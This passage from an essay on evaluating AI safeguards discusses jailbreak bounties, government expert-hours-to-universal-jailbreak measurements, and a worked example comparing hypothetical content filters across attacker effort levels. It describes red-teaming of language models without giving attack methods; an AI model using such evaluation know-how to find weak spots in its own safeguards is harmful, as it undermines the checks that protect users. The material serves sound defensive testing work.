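Anthropic still measures effort in hours. In January 2026 it reported that about 1,700 hours of attacks on a newer version had revealed one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. Prizes have also risen, from Anthropic's original maximum of $15,000 to OpenAI's latest offer of $50,000. A higher prize attracts some people who would have kept their attacks private at $15,000, but it also persuades others to work longer. If someone claims the prize, the developer can't tell whether the extra money bought an existing attack or paid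 for a new one.

### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures safeguards by how long its own experts take to defeat them. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it compared two models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 10 minutes on the first and more than seven hours on the second. The institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

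Unlike an average success rate, this measure doesn't depend on how many weak attacks a collection contains, and a developer can compare it with the time an attacker might be willing to spend. But seven hours is how long it takes experienced professionals who specialize in attacking models. A beginner might need months or never succeed.

The comparison also uses only two search times, and luck plays a large part in any search. Suppose the time to a first success varies like the wait for a random event. If the two models were equally hard to break, the second search would still take at least 42 times as long as the first in about one comparison out of 43. An improvement is therefore the better explanation, but its size is very uncertain. Several teams working separately on each model would give a much better estimate, as long as the tester also counts the teams that run out of time. Leaving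 them out would make the safeguards look weaker, because only the quick successes would remain.

### Detection as a curve

Suppose a company wants to choose between three filters. For each filter, it hires 20 teams at each of four levels of effort, and every team submits its best attack when its time is up. Experts confirm that each attack works on the same model without a filter. The company then makes two guesses about how often each level of effort occurs among real attempts. The first guess is that nearly all attackers are casual, and the second is that serious attackers are common.

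| | 1 hour | 8 hours | 40 hours | 160 hours | Overall, first guess | Overall, second guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts, first guess | 90% | 8% | 1.5% | 0.5% | | |
| Share of attempts, second guess | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | | |
| Filter X catches | 98% | 90% | 60% | 20% | 96.4% | 86.0% |
| Filter Y catches | 95% | 88% | 75% | 50% | 93.9% | 87.7% |
| Filter Z catches | 94% | 85% | 58% | 18% | 92.4% | 82.1% |

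(The percentages are true rates. With 20 attacks per level, the company would see rougher ones.)

X catches more than Z at every level, so the company can drop Z without knowing anything about real attackers. The choice between X and Y depends on which guess is right, because X leads by 2.5 points if attackers are mostly casual and Y leads by 1.7 if they aren't.

Some comparisons of X and Y don't require guessing how common each kind of attacker is. Switching from X to Y lowers the detection rate by at most 3 points at the lower effort levels and raises it by 30 at the highest. Y's detection rate falls to 50% at 160 hours of work. X's falls to 50% at about 57 hours, assuming it drops steadily with each doubling of effort between 40 and 160 hours. A company that mainly fears a few well-funded attackers should therefore choose Y, even if it believes the first guess about how common they are.

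Measuring the curve takes 4,180 hours of work per filter, 3,200 of them at the highest level. At $100 an hour, that costs $418,000. Even then, the 30-point difference between X and Y at the highest level has a margin of error of about 28 points.

A tester who only wants an overall percentage would spend the money differently. In sampling theory, the most efficient number of attacks at each level is proportional to wσ/√c, where w is the level's share of attempts, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome there and c is the cost of one attack. For Y and the second guess, that means about 55 one-hour attacks for every 160-hour one. This split is sensible for estimating the share of attempts a filter stops, but it provides almost no information about the highest level. The company should decide which question it wants to answer before it hires anyone.

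### Who stays away, and what moves

Paying for labour reduces the selection problem but doesn't remove it. Bounties still miss people who have a better use for their attacks, and those who accept a contract have usually passed background checks and often know the same published research as the developer. Criminals with the same 160 hours might try something else. A rate at the 160-hour level describes what the hired teams could do in that time, and it applies to criminals only if their attacks are about as hard to catch as the teams' attacks. Attacks recovered from real incidents can partly check this. If they resemble none of the hired teams' attacks, the teams were probably a poor substitute for criminals.

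Effort levels also go out of date. FIDO warns that an attack's level may change as more people learn how to mount it. In 2023 it added deepfake videos to its tests, and it now classes a video made from a single photograph with a cheap tool as Level A, the same level as a paper printout. iBeta introduced Level 3 in 2025 because attackers were becoming more sophisticated. Biometric Update's *Yoti's passive biometric liveness detection first to pass iBeta Level 3 PAD*, another sponsored article, cites Yoti's chief executive as saying that 66 companies had passed Level 2 by then.

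Under their rules, smartcard laboratories stop awarding points for the time and expertise that went into developing an attack once the certification bodies consider it mature. The tables also need revising. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2025), the European Union's version, replaced one from April 2024. AI may require faster revision, as XBOW's six-day Chrome exploit suggests, and O'Donoghue lists AI agents as a new topic in rating the time needed for software attacks.

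Suppose new AI tools let attackers achieve in one hour what used to take eight, in eight hours what took 40, and in 40 what took 160, while attackers work no longer than before and the two invented filters stay the same. Under the second guess, Y's overall catch rate falls from 87.7% to between 74% and 76.5%, and X's from 86% to between 66% and 67%. These are ranges because nobody has tested what attackers can now achieve in 160 hours, and they assume that extra capability never makes an attack easier to catch. Under the first guess, X loses its lead of 2.5 points, and both filters catch about 86% of attacks. A company that expects such tools soon has a good reason to choose Y whichever guess it believes.

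Testers should therefore record which AI tools the teams used, and repeat at least the lower-effort levels when better tools appear. A label such as "40 hours of expert work" needs a date, because better tools can change how long an attack takes.

Y's detection rate above the highest level tested is a guess. Across the tested levels, the rate falls by 7 points, then 13, then 25. At 640 hours it could stay at 50%, drop another 25 points to 25%, or continue the pattern of roughly doubling losses and reach zero. All three fit the data. If attackers above 160 hours make up 1% of attempts but do 40% of the harm, this uncertainty changes the overall detection rate by at most half a point, but it changes the share of harm prevented by up to 20 points. Only a more expensive test can narrow that range.
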